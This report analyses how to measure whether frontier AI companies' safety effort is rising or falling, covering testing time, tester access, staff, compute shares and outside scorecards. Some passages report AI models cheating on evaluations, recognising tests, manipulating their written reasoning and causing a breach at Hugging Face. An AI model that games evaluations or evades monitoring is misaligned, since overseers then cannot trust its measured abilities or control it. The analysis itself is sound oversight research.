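Chance of finding the flaw = 1 − exp(−rate × days)

The rate measures how quickly the tests find a flaw of this kind. A team that tests by hand for 30 days at a rate of 0.05 per day has a 78% chance of finding such a flaw. A team with better automated tests and a rate of 0.2 per day has an 86% chance after only 10 days.

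The result depends on the assumptions. If the second team needs four of its ten days to get its tests running, its chance falls to 70%, below the slower team's. Tests would also have to improve a great deal to make up for the cuts that the Financial Times reported. For one week of testing to match six months, they would have to find flaws about 26 times as fast.

Automation may not speed up every kind of search. Automated tests can check for thousands of known problems overnight, but they may never find a danger that nobody thought to include, however long they run. Human experts who explore a model freely may find such dangers, but slowly. The abilities that took two months to discover in GPT-4 may have been of this kind, though better tests might have revealed them in the first week.

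OpenAI could support its reply by running its older, slower process and its automated one on the same model and publishing what each found. Without that comparison, the shorter testing time that The Decoder reported could reflect either weaker testing or better tools, and it is unclear whether OpenAI accepted more risk.

### Limits on outside testers' access

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers decide who may test a model and how, and that outside testers rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant this access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Chan attributes both the short testing windows and the limited access to testers' dependence on the companies.

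OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the later GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information, and that the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information, so METR (2026) warned readers not to treat the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as robust formal oversight.

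Some limits on access also have a security purpose. Apollo had rate-limited access to the private reasoning of o3 and o4-mini. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats this as a useful precedent because rate limits make it harder to extract sensitive information on a large scale. But a limit that protects a model from theft can still leave a tester with too little data, so readers can learn little from the limit alone unless the tester also reports which tests it had to drop.

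Testers can get deeper access even as reports stop stating how much time they had. METR did not say how long its test of GPT-5.6 Sol lasted, but it listed what OpenAI had provided, including the final model, its raw reasoning, a "railfree" version and answers to questions about internal risks. METR still could not measure the model's abilities reliably, because the model cheated so often. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 11 hours. Counting cheating as success raised that figure above 270 hours, beyond what METR's tests could measure. More days with the same tests would not have settled which figure was closer. Apollo Research (2026) argues that, as models learn to recognize tests, outsiders increasingly need access to the models' internal workings.

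Governments can also restrict access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without letting the UK AI Security Institute test it first. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The reason is unclear, since the institute had been able to test the previous version, Mythos 5.

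Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The administration had reversed that request by October 11, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

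A record of the UK institute's access would therefore show a sudden loss in September 2026, at least part of which had little to do with competition between companies. A record of all outside testing would look different, because METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Opus 5.5, done in partnership with Anthropic and published on the day of the model's release.

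### Risk before release

Pre-release testing protects the public only from harm that begins after release. Companies use their models internally first, and a model can do damage during that use or during a test, as one did in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. Axios reported that Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, wrote afterwards, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." A longer gap before release could mean that a dangerous model runs inside the company for more weeks.

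METR has begun to shift its work accordingly. It lists six evaluation reports done in partnership with developers in 2025 and only two in 2026 up to September, but it also carried out two broader risk assessment exercises in 2026. Counting only the evaluation reports would show a steep drop in outside testing and miss these exercises. METR now also proposes to study companies' internal incidents, their control over AI agents and how much AI is speeding up their research.

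### What to record instead

Researchers at RUSI, a British defense and security institute, found that testers' access varies enormously between companies and countries and that there is no agreed vocabulary for describing it, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. A useful record of access over time would need at least five facts about each test, plus the dates of the model's first internal use and public release.

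The first is tester-hours. Two people working for fifteen days and ten people working for three both provide 240 hours at eight hours a day, even though one published testing window is five times as long as the other.

The computing budget matters too, because a larger one lets testers do more automated testing in a day. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) for each attempt at a task. This was METR's highest budget up to then, although METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

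The third fact is the testers' level of access, including usage caps and whether they could read the model's reasoning, switch off its safeguards or examine its internal workings. The fourth is which version they tested and how it differed from the public release.

Researchers should record whether a finding could delay the release. METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before OpenAI released it, which left little time to fix a serious problem. Ticong notes that earlier tests by government researchers did lead Anthropic to change its defenses. Even three days of testing can affect a release if the company has agreed in advance to wait for the results, which a month of testing cannot do if the tester reports after the launch.

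## Safety staff, spending and computing power, in absolute terms and relative to capability

OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined, and in July 2023 it promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, usually measured as time on the specialized chips that train and run AI models.

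OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team, who said that it had never received anything close to 20%. They said that OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and researchers could ask for more in between, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote that it was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. According to Tech Brew, a later report in the New Yorker put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

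The promise was also too vague to check. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth. The first reading would have given the team about four times as much computing power over the four years as either of the others. A team with 1% to 2% in its first year would have been on schedule under the last reading. All three readings count only the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promise would have shrunk as a share of the company's computing power each time it acquired more.

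These reports are strong evidence that OpenAI fell short of its promise, but weaker evidence that its practice got worse. Five sources said the shortage deepened after November 2023, when the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the team had lacked computing power from the start. If that is right, the team's computing power was low throughout rather than falling.

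### Teams that closed, merged and opened

When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, it reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. Kahn reported that, besides the team's two leaders, at least six safety researchers from various teams had left in the preceding months. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more departures, including the cofounder John Schulman. Such lists leave out new hires, so they cannot show whether OpenAI had fewer safety researchers than before. They also cannot show whether the industry lost safety researchers, since some may have joined rivals' safety teams.

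Two reorganizations in the summer of 2026 are harder to interpret. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president in July, when its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, at the end of that month. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both accounts, which largely agree on the new arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams handle biological and cybersecurity risks separately. Nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI added that the senior staff responsible for these risks all report to its new head of safety, Saachi Jain.

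The number of safety staff would not change here, and the number of safety teams would fall by one or stay the same, depending on whose description the researcher accepted. The more serious concern is that there may no longer be a single team that sees all the risks together, and neither number measures that. To judge it, outsiders would need to know who can delay a release and whether the separate teams share what they find.

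OpenAI's own lists of teams are an unreliable guide to its safety staffing. OpenAI named seven safety subteams and projects for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, and the same seven plus Preparedness for the *AI Safety Index* of July 2026. Preparedness was not new, so the longer list reflects how OpenAI filled in the form. The July list also named Heidecke as one of the two leaders, which was out of date within weeks of publication.

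Other companies have added teams or begun to mention them. Anthropic introduced a safeguards research team in 2025. In the 2026 survey, the Chinese developer Z.ai listed a Safety Center, and Meta listed an AI security team and a group for preparedness, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment. Meta did not answer the two 2025 surveys, so the surveys don't show when it founded either team.

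Even less is public about spending than about staff. In its 2026 survey answers, OpenAI pointed to an initial $25 billion commitment by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, but that sum covers both curing disease and "AI resilience", with no stated split. In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of it within a year. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, moved to the foundation to lead the resilience work. Tracking only the company's own safety spending and staff over time would leave out the foundation's money and count Zaremba's move as a loss.

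### Who counted, and whom

The Future of Life Institute asks companies how many full-time technical staff work mainly on safety research, and tells them to count each person only once. Most companies do not give a number. OpenAI has answered three times by naming or describing its teams, and Anthropic has done the same twice. The table gives the available figures, including xAI's from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) and two estimates for the whole field from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*.

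| Date | Who counted | Whom they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* | Technical and non-technical staff across the field | 300 and 100 |
| May 2024 | Kahn | Staff left on OpenAI's Superalignment team | About 25 |
| 2025 | *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* | Technical and non-technical staff across the field | 600 and 500 |
| July 2025 | xAI, for the Future of Life Institute | Safety engineers and product safety staff | 3 and 1 |
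| December 2025 | Z.ai, for the Future of Life Institute | Evaluation, safety and post-training teams | 20 to 30 |
| July 2026 | Z.ai, for the Future of Life Institute | Safety Center | 10+ |

Z.ai's two figures for its safety staff, from seven months apart, are not comparable. The first included the post-training team, which shapes how a trained model responds to users and does much work unrelated to safety. The second covered only a center for product safety. The apparent drop of half or more therefore supports no conclusion about Z.ai's caution.

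xAI reported four people in July 2025 and gave no number in December. It did not answer the 2026 survey, and that year's index found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. A fall from four to none would be serious, but a company that has stopped answering can look the same from outside.

The count of staff across the whole field rose from 400 to 1,100. Technical staff doubled while non-technical staff, such as policy researchers, grew fivefold, so the technical share fell from 75% to about 55%. The count depends on how thorough the author's search was. After publication, a reader named organizations that the author had never come across, and the author promised to add them. If the 2025 search was more thorough than the 2022 one, part of the growth comes from better counting.

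Research output is another possible substitute for staff counts. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collects the titles and dates of publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and uses an AI model to estimate from each title how likely the work is to be about safety, capabilities or something else. It then rounds each safety estimate to yes or no and fits a separate trend for each company.

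Rounding can distort the share. If ten papers each have a 40% chance of being about safety, the method counts none of them, although about four probably are. The companies' data also come from different places, an index of papers for DeepMind and posts on company websites for the other two. According to the analysis, readers should therefore discount the gap between DeepMind and the other two, and DeepMind's share is a better guide to how researchers spend their time.

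Even a perfect classifier of papers would measure only the research that companies choose to publish. If a company starts keeping its capabilities research secret, the share of its papers that are about safety will rise even if it does no more safety work than before.

### Shares of computing power

In September 2026, Anthropic released an estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic chose what to count as safety work, and that week may not have been typical. If a large training run had doubled the total that week, the same safety work would have made up about 3%.

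The figure is still more useful than most because Anthropic presented it as one of a set of measures to track over time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor such numbers. The company also expected the numbers to shift if companies agreed to slow down together.

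In 2023, OpenAI promised to use 20% of the chips it had secured for research on controlling future systems. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the monitoring introduced after the Hugging Face breach uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Plotting the two figures together would wrongly suggest that OpenAI had finally kept its promise.

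Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a standard disclosure that independent auditors would verify. Their illustrative company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, 4% on other research, which includes safety, and 4% on classifiers that screen for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers. Safety's share in this example could be calculated as 4% of all computing power, 8% if the classifiers are included, or 5.9% of research computing alone. The last figure is close to Anthropic's 6%, but only because both use the same kind of denominator.

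In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a log in which a company records the user, model, data and type of chip for every job. Auditors would weight the chips by type before adding them up, because a team with 2% of the chips has well under 2% of the computing power if, like Superalignment, it gets the oldest ones. Dean and Larsen estimate that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to check whether a company had cut its capabilities research from 64% to 20%. But if the error is six percentage points of all computing power, it is larger than the 4% for other research.

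### What counts as safety work

All these numbers depend on what counts as safety work. For example, refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, can stop a user from getting help with a weapon, but it also makes the model easier to sell to a bank worried about its reputation. In its survey, the institute tries to separate this kind of immediate product safety from longer-term research, but xAI described its three safety engineers as doing both.

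Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define the work that makes AI more capable, rather than safety work. They concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They would therefore rather mislabel harmless work as capabilities research than miss capabilities research, and they treat work that needs little computing power as negligible.

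Those choices make sense for a rule meant to slow AI progress, as they want, but would make a poor measure of safety effort. Ambiguous safety work would count as capabilities research, and a team that interviews biologists about weapons would hardly count at all. A company that wants a high safety share will instead classify ambiguous work as safety. Researchers could publish a narrow count and a broad one, with the same definitions each year. If both fall, the way ambiguous work is classified is unlikely to be the reason.

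Headcounts also ignore what each person has to work with. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a model in which people and chips each limit what the other can achieve:

Research progress ∝ labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

The model describes progress in AI software, so it is only a rough guide to safety research. Under it, a team that triples its staff but gets no more computing power progresses about 1.8 times as fast. A team that gets a tenth of the computing power it expected makes about 35% of the expected progress. Superalignment's 25 people may therefore have made only as much progress as a far smaller team with the computing power it expected.

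### When AI agents do part of the research

Headcount measured research effort reasonably well while people did all the research. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). It also estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research computing power, so estimates of AI's contribution also depend on what is measured.

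An example with invented staff numbers shows how much agent use can affect safety's share of the work. A company has 100 safety researchers and 900 others, so safety has 10% of the researchers. The others each use agents at OpenAI's average rate of 3.1 agent-days per day. Safety's share of all working days, human and AI, is 6.5% if the safety researchers use agents half as much as the others and 16.3% if they use them twice as much, with the same staff in both cases.

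Differences of this size are plausible, since OpenAI's median researcher spent more than $600 a day on agents and those at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. OpenAI's published ratio covers the whole research organization. Outsiders would learn more from a separate ratio for safety teams than from a headcount.

However, a day of an agent's work is not equivalent to a day of a person's. More than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and researchers rarely hand over high-level planning. Agents may help a lot when a safety team needs thousands of test questions, but fairly little when the team does not know what to test. Adding agent-days to human days has the same weakness as counting testing days.

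### What to divide by

An absolute measure is an amount of safety effort alone, such as the number of safety staff. A capability-relative measure compares that effort with how capable or dangerous the models are. An absolute measure can easily move in the opposite direction from a capability-relative one, or from one that divides safety effort by something else.

Suppose a company's safety staff grow from 100 to 300 while its total staff grow from 1,000 to 6,000. The company has 200 more safety staff, but their share of total staff has halved from 10% to 5%, so the company would probably cite the increase in number and its critics the fall in share.

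Whether the halved share reflects neglect depends on whom the company hired. Suppose it had 500 researchers at the start, including safety staff, and has 1,500 now. Safety staff make up 20% of the researchers in both years, and their share of total staff fell only because the company hired thousands of people in sales and support. Levinson's adjustment for industrial composition addressed the same kind of error in pollution costs.

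The table adds four other denominators, with invented values for this company.

| Denominator | Earlier year | Later year | Safety staff per unit, earlier | Safety staff per unit, later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 1,000 | 6,000 | 10 per 100 staff | 5 per 100 staff | −50% |
| Research spending | $1 billion | $8 billion | 100 per $1 billion | 37.5 per $1 billion | −62.5% |
| Releases | 2 | 10 | 50 per release | 30 per release | −40% |
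| Users | 100 million | 200 million | 1 per million | 1.5 per million | +50% |
| Capability index | 130 points | 150 points | 0.77 per point | 2 per point | +160% |

Comparing safety computing with research computing is a better way to measure a company's priorities than counting safety staff per dollar of research spending. If most new spending goes on chips, the number of safety staff per dollar will fall at any company that grows, however careful it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) offers outside estimates of the computing power that five developers use for research and for running their models. These could supply the research figure for companies that do not cooperate, but only the companies know how much computing power they use for safety.

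Safety's share of research computing also doesn't show where the extra computing power for safety came from. Larsen and Dean's illustrative company could double its safety research from 4% to 8% of all computing power by serving fewer customers, which would raise safety's share of research computing to 11.1%. If it took the same amount from capabilities research instead, the share would be 11.8%. The two shares are almost identical, but dangerous abilities would arrive on the old schedule in the first case and later in the second. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled this choice economically and found that taking computing power from capabilities research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new ability arrives, but delays benefits to customers.

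The number of releases suits work that a company must repeat for every model, such as pre-release tests. But it counts a small update the same as a major new model, and it misses the risk from models that a company uses only internally.

The number of users is a sensible denominator for harms that grow with the number of conversations, such as bad advice to people in distress. It is much less suitable for the severe risks that safety frameworks cover, because one skilled attacker with access to a model like GPT-6 Astra could do a lot of damage, and the model that broke into Hugging Face had no public users.

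### The trouble with dividing by capability

Capability seems to be the right denominator for severe risks, because a more capable model can do more harm. But capability has no natural unit. Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that combines results from many tests into one score, on which Astra has 169 points. The index's zero is set by convention, so ratios between scores are meaningless. A model with 150 points is ahead of one with 130 but not "15% more capable", just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

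Dividing by such a score can therefore show either a rise or a fall, depending on where the scale's zero is set. In the table, the index rises from 130 to 150 and safety staff per point rise from 0.77 to 2, a 160% increase. If the index's publisher subtracted 125 from every score, the company's staff, its models and the distances between their scores would all stay the same. But the two scores would become 5 and 25, and safety staff per point would fall from 20 to 12, a 40% decrease.

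One way around this is to use only the difference between two scores, which does not depend on where zero is. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, assumed that danger doubles with every five points on Epoch's index. The reasoning is that the length of the tasks a model could complete, as METR measures it, used to double about every five points. The increase in danger is then

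Increase in danger = 2^(difference in points ÷ 5)

For the company in the example, a rise of 20 points means 16 times the danger, while its safety staff has only tripled. But whether staff have kept up with danger depends on the assumed doubling rate. If danger doubles every 10 points, it has only quadrupled, and staff have nearly kept up. If doubling takes more than about 12.6 points, staff have grown faster than danger. Nobody has measured this rate, and ptd calls the assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate. Longer tasks may also matter much more for cyberattacks than for some other risks.

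A more workable measure is the share of known dangerous abilities that a company tested for and, where its model had them, guarded against. This share has a true zero, because a company that tested for nothing scores zero. It also accounts for growing capability without an index, because the list of dangerous abilities gets longer as models learn to do more. If a company covers 8 of 10 abilities one year and 9 of 15 two years later, its coverage has fallen from 80% to 60%, even though it covers one more ability.

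The list has to come from outside the company, or at least its essential items have to stay fixed. Otherwise a company can raise its score by shortening the list. A score based on OpenAI's own list could have risen in 2025, when the company removed mass persuasion from its framework.

Some of the data already exist. For its July 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had tested their models by training them further on dangerous tasks. Zhipu (now Z.ai) said it had done so in five areas, including biology and cyberattacks, while xAI and OpenAI said they had not. OpenAI argued that testing versions of its models without refusal training was enough, since it does not release the files outsiders would need to retrain them. Anyone compiling a coverage score would have to decide whether that counts as a test. The 2026 index recorded a clearer gap at xAI, which had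 no test data on AI research and development.

A company could score 100% on coverage by running a single weak test for each ability on the list, so each test needs to meet a minimum standard, such as still separating stronger models from weaker ones. Coverage also leaves out abilities that nobody has thought to list.

### Whether effort has to grow with capability

OpenAI's leaders have accepted in principle that safety effort should rise with the danger. When Leike resigned in 2024, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model". In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety". By this standard, a company would have become less cautious if its safety staff stayed the same while its models became able to break into well-defended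 computers, even if its rules hadn't changed.

ptd looks to nuclear power for a benchmark. Safety often takes 20% to 30% of the capital costs of a plant, by ptd's account, so AI companies should commit to spending 25% of their computing power on safety once models reach 205 points. That is 36 points above Astra, or about 147 times the danger on ptd's assumption. The comparison with nuclear plants is loose, because a reactor's design hardly changes once it is running, while AI companies replace their models within months.

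There are good reasons to think that safety effort doesn't need to grow as fast as danger. A company that has built a monitor for AI agents can often reuse it on the next model with modest changes. More capable models can also help write tests, find security flaws and study other models. Pachocki calls the need to build defensive systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he hopes that companies will slow down.

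In Gan's model, safety research builds knowledge that reduces later danger, so early work helps for longer. If the developer shifts computing power from customers to safety early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the starting risk is lower. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. But if early work does help for longer, a safety share that starts high and then declines could be part of a careful plan, so the decline alone would not show that standards had fallen.

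Much depends on how quickly safety tools become less useful. Some already have, including the two cybersecurity tests that OpenAI retired. Pachocki also warned that companies can rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning, because newer models can manipulate it or do complex tasks without it.

Work on safeguards may not have to double when a model is twice as dangerous as its predecessor, because some of the old safeguards can be reused. Suppose the first model needs 100 units of work on safeguards and its successor needs 200 units' worth, and that adapting an old safeguard takes a tenth of the work of building a new one. If 80 of the original 100 units still work, the company needs 120 units of work to build new safeguards and 8 to adapt the old ones, for a total of 128, or 28% more than for the first model. If only 30 still work, the total is 173, or 73% more. Companies could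 make such estimates much less speculative by publishing how many of the tests and monitors they built for one model still worked on the next.

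## Outside scores of companies and their safety frameworks

Figures for staff and computing power come mostly from the companies themselves. Outside groups have instead graded companies on what they publish. Grades are easy to compare across companies and years, but a grade can change because either the company or the grader did something differently.

### Scoring a framework criterion by criterion

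SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, has produced the most detailed scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governance, and each of these four groups makes up a quarter of the total score.

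A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and 50% means it covers the subject moderately well but leaves important gaps. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

One criterion is whether the company has defined, at least in words, the most risk it will accept. In its May 2025 framework, Anthropic promised safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The scorers objected that Anthropic never defined an acceptable level, but gave it 25% because its capability thresholds imply a limit, such as a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. OpenAI scored 50%. Meta scored 75%, and its framework names particular outcomes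 to prevent, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company. Two related criteria require the same limit in numbers. Anthropic scored zero on both, which brought its average for defining a risk limit down to 8%.

Anthropic still came first overall with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing score on every criterion would reach 54%, so most companies could triple their scores by copying promises others have already made.

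These low scores depend on the criteria used, so they are not evidence of a decline. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had earlier scored company policies against 42 practices recommended by the British government, and the best company met 82% of them.

The 54% figure may also overstate how easy good promises are to keep. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may face less pressure to act on what they write. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

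### The weight of a single promise

Critics have paid most attention to companies' promises to pause if they cannot make a model safe enough. SaferAI rates this promise under a single criterion, worth 3.25% of the total score. Anthropic scored 50% on it, which contributed about 1.6 percentage points to its overall score of 34%.

If Anthropic had deleted its promise to stop and changed nothing else, its total would have dropped to about 32%. Promising a management risk committee like G42's would have added 1.4 points, and promising internal audits like Microsoft's would have added 0.6. Together, these two promises would have raised its total slightly above its original level.

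Fixed weights make the scores easier to repeat, but several modest improvements can hide the loss of an important promise in the total score. Anyone using these scores to look for lowered standards should therefore follow each criterion as well as the total.

### SaferAI's ratings since 2024

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, on a scale from 0 to 5. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reports that Anthropic led with 2.2 and that xAI scored zero because it had published almost nothing about managing risk. By July 2025, SaferAI had switched to percentage scores and 65 criteria (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025).

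| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | Stelling and colleagues, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 out of 5 | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "Weak" | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | "Weak" | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0 out of 5 | 18% | 16% |

MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) described developers as generally improving and gave Meta's rise from 14% to 22% as an example. Anthropic's score seems to have fallen, since its earlier 2.2 out of 5 is equivalent to 44%, which is higher than its later score. But the 2024 ratings covered all of a company's public documents, including system cards and research papers, while the later ones covered only frameworks. This change would have lowered the score of a company that describes much of its safety work in other documents. The gains at Meta and xAI are more likely to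 reflect real improvements in written rules, because both companies published frameworks in 2025.

The last two columns use the same number of criteria, so they are much easier to compare. Three companies lost a point or two and none gained. Anthropic's May 2025 framework stayed in force until February 2026, so its one-point loss probably came from rescoring. A one-point change in any company's total is therefore too small to interpret.

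xAI's two-point loss has a clearer cause, because it revised its framework in August 2025 and replaced several firm promises with optional ones. Google DeepMind also revised its framework during the study. Stelling and colleagues list five changes that lowered its scores on particular criteria, yet its total stayed at 20%, presumably because of gains elsewhere.

### Grades from a panel of experts

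The Future of Life Institute uses a looser method for its AI Safety Index. In the Summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (companies' plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

The institute's staff collect the evidence on each indicator. Reviewers then decide how much each indicator should count and give each company one letter grade per domain. Not every reviewer grades every domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain scores.

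Without fixed weights, a reviewer can treat a broken pledge as decisive, which SaferAI's system doesn't allow. But two reviewers can read the same evidence and grade different things.

The index covers practice and outcomes as well as written rules, so its rankings can differ from SaferAI's. SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while Google DeepMind scored well above Meta in the index. The two systems still overlap, because the index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks.

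### Whether the grades show a decline

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of the index. The third, Winter 2025, kept 32 of the second edition's 34 indicators and added three. The fourth kept all 35 and added two. Despite these changes, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places in each of the last three editions. Grades for existential safety have also stayed low. No company scored above a D in the second or third edition, and Anthropic and OpenAI reached D+ in the fourth.

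The last two editions, about seven months apart, allow the closest comparison. Eight companies appear in both.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 |
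| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |
| Average | 1.56 | 1.39 | −0.16 |

By letter grade, four companies fell, one rose and three stayed the same, but by numerical score seven of the eight fell. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03 points and its letter grade dropped, while Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as far and it kept its C. OpenAI's score is so close to the boundary that the Summer 2026 edition lists the company as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

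The average fell by 0.16, about half the distance between a C and a C+. Including Mistral, which was new in the Summer 2026 edition and came last, would overstate the fall as 0.28.

If each company's score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least seven of the eight would fall only about 3.5% of the time. But this assumes the eight results are independent. The same panel graded all the companies, so a change in the panel or its expectations could lower most of the scores at once.

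The two new indicators, one on companies' responses to safety incidents and one on military uses of their AI, are an unlikely cause. Both belong to the current harms domain, where grades mostly improved or held steady.

| Domain | Companies that rose | Unchanged | Companies that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Current harms | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 3 | 3 | 2 |
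| Existential safety | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Information sharing | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Changes in who answered the institute's survey explain more about individual companies' scores than about the overall decline. xAI stopped answering and lost 0.52 points, while Meta started answering and gained 0.22. Answering is itself one of the indicators, and the answers also give reviewers more evidence that can raise a company's score. Leaving out both companies hardly changes the result, since the other six companies' scores fell by an average of 0.17 points.

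DeepSeek accounts for more than half of that remaining fall. Most of the argument about falling standards concerns the three leading companies, whose overall scores fell by only 0.04 points on average.

### Changes in the graders

Two of the eight Winter 2025 reviewers had left by the next edition, and one new reviewer had joined. Assuming every reviewer graded every domain, the average would have fallen by 0.16 without any company changing if the two who left had graded about two-thirds of a point more generously than everyone else. That is roughly the difference between a C and a B−, which is a plausible gap between experts. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened. It could let them check without naming anyone by publishing the average grades of only the six reviewers who served both times.

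A stricter panel would probably not explain the whole pattern. If the panel had marked every company down equally, Anthropic's score would have fallen as much as DeepSeek's, unless Anthropic had improved enough to account for the difference.

Reviewers who stay on the panel can also change their expectations. The institute tells them to grade against absolute standards, but for the Summer 2026 edition it gave them the relevant parts of new laws in California, New York and Illinois, alongside the European code of practice they had seen before. A reviewer impressed by a voluntary practice in 2025 may see it as mere compliance a year later.

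The models also became more dangerous between the two editions, so a reviewer who judges precautions relative to the models' capabilities may give the same precautions a lower grade.

In 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for more detail about their financial and other ties to outside testers. Reviewers then criticized the payments that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer such testers. If those payments were already common in 2025, part of the fall in risk assessment grades came from reviewers learning more about the companies' existing practices.

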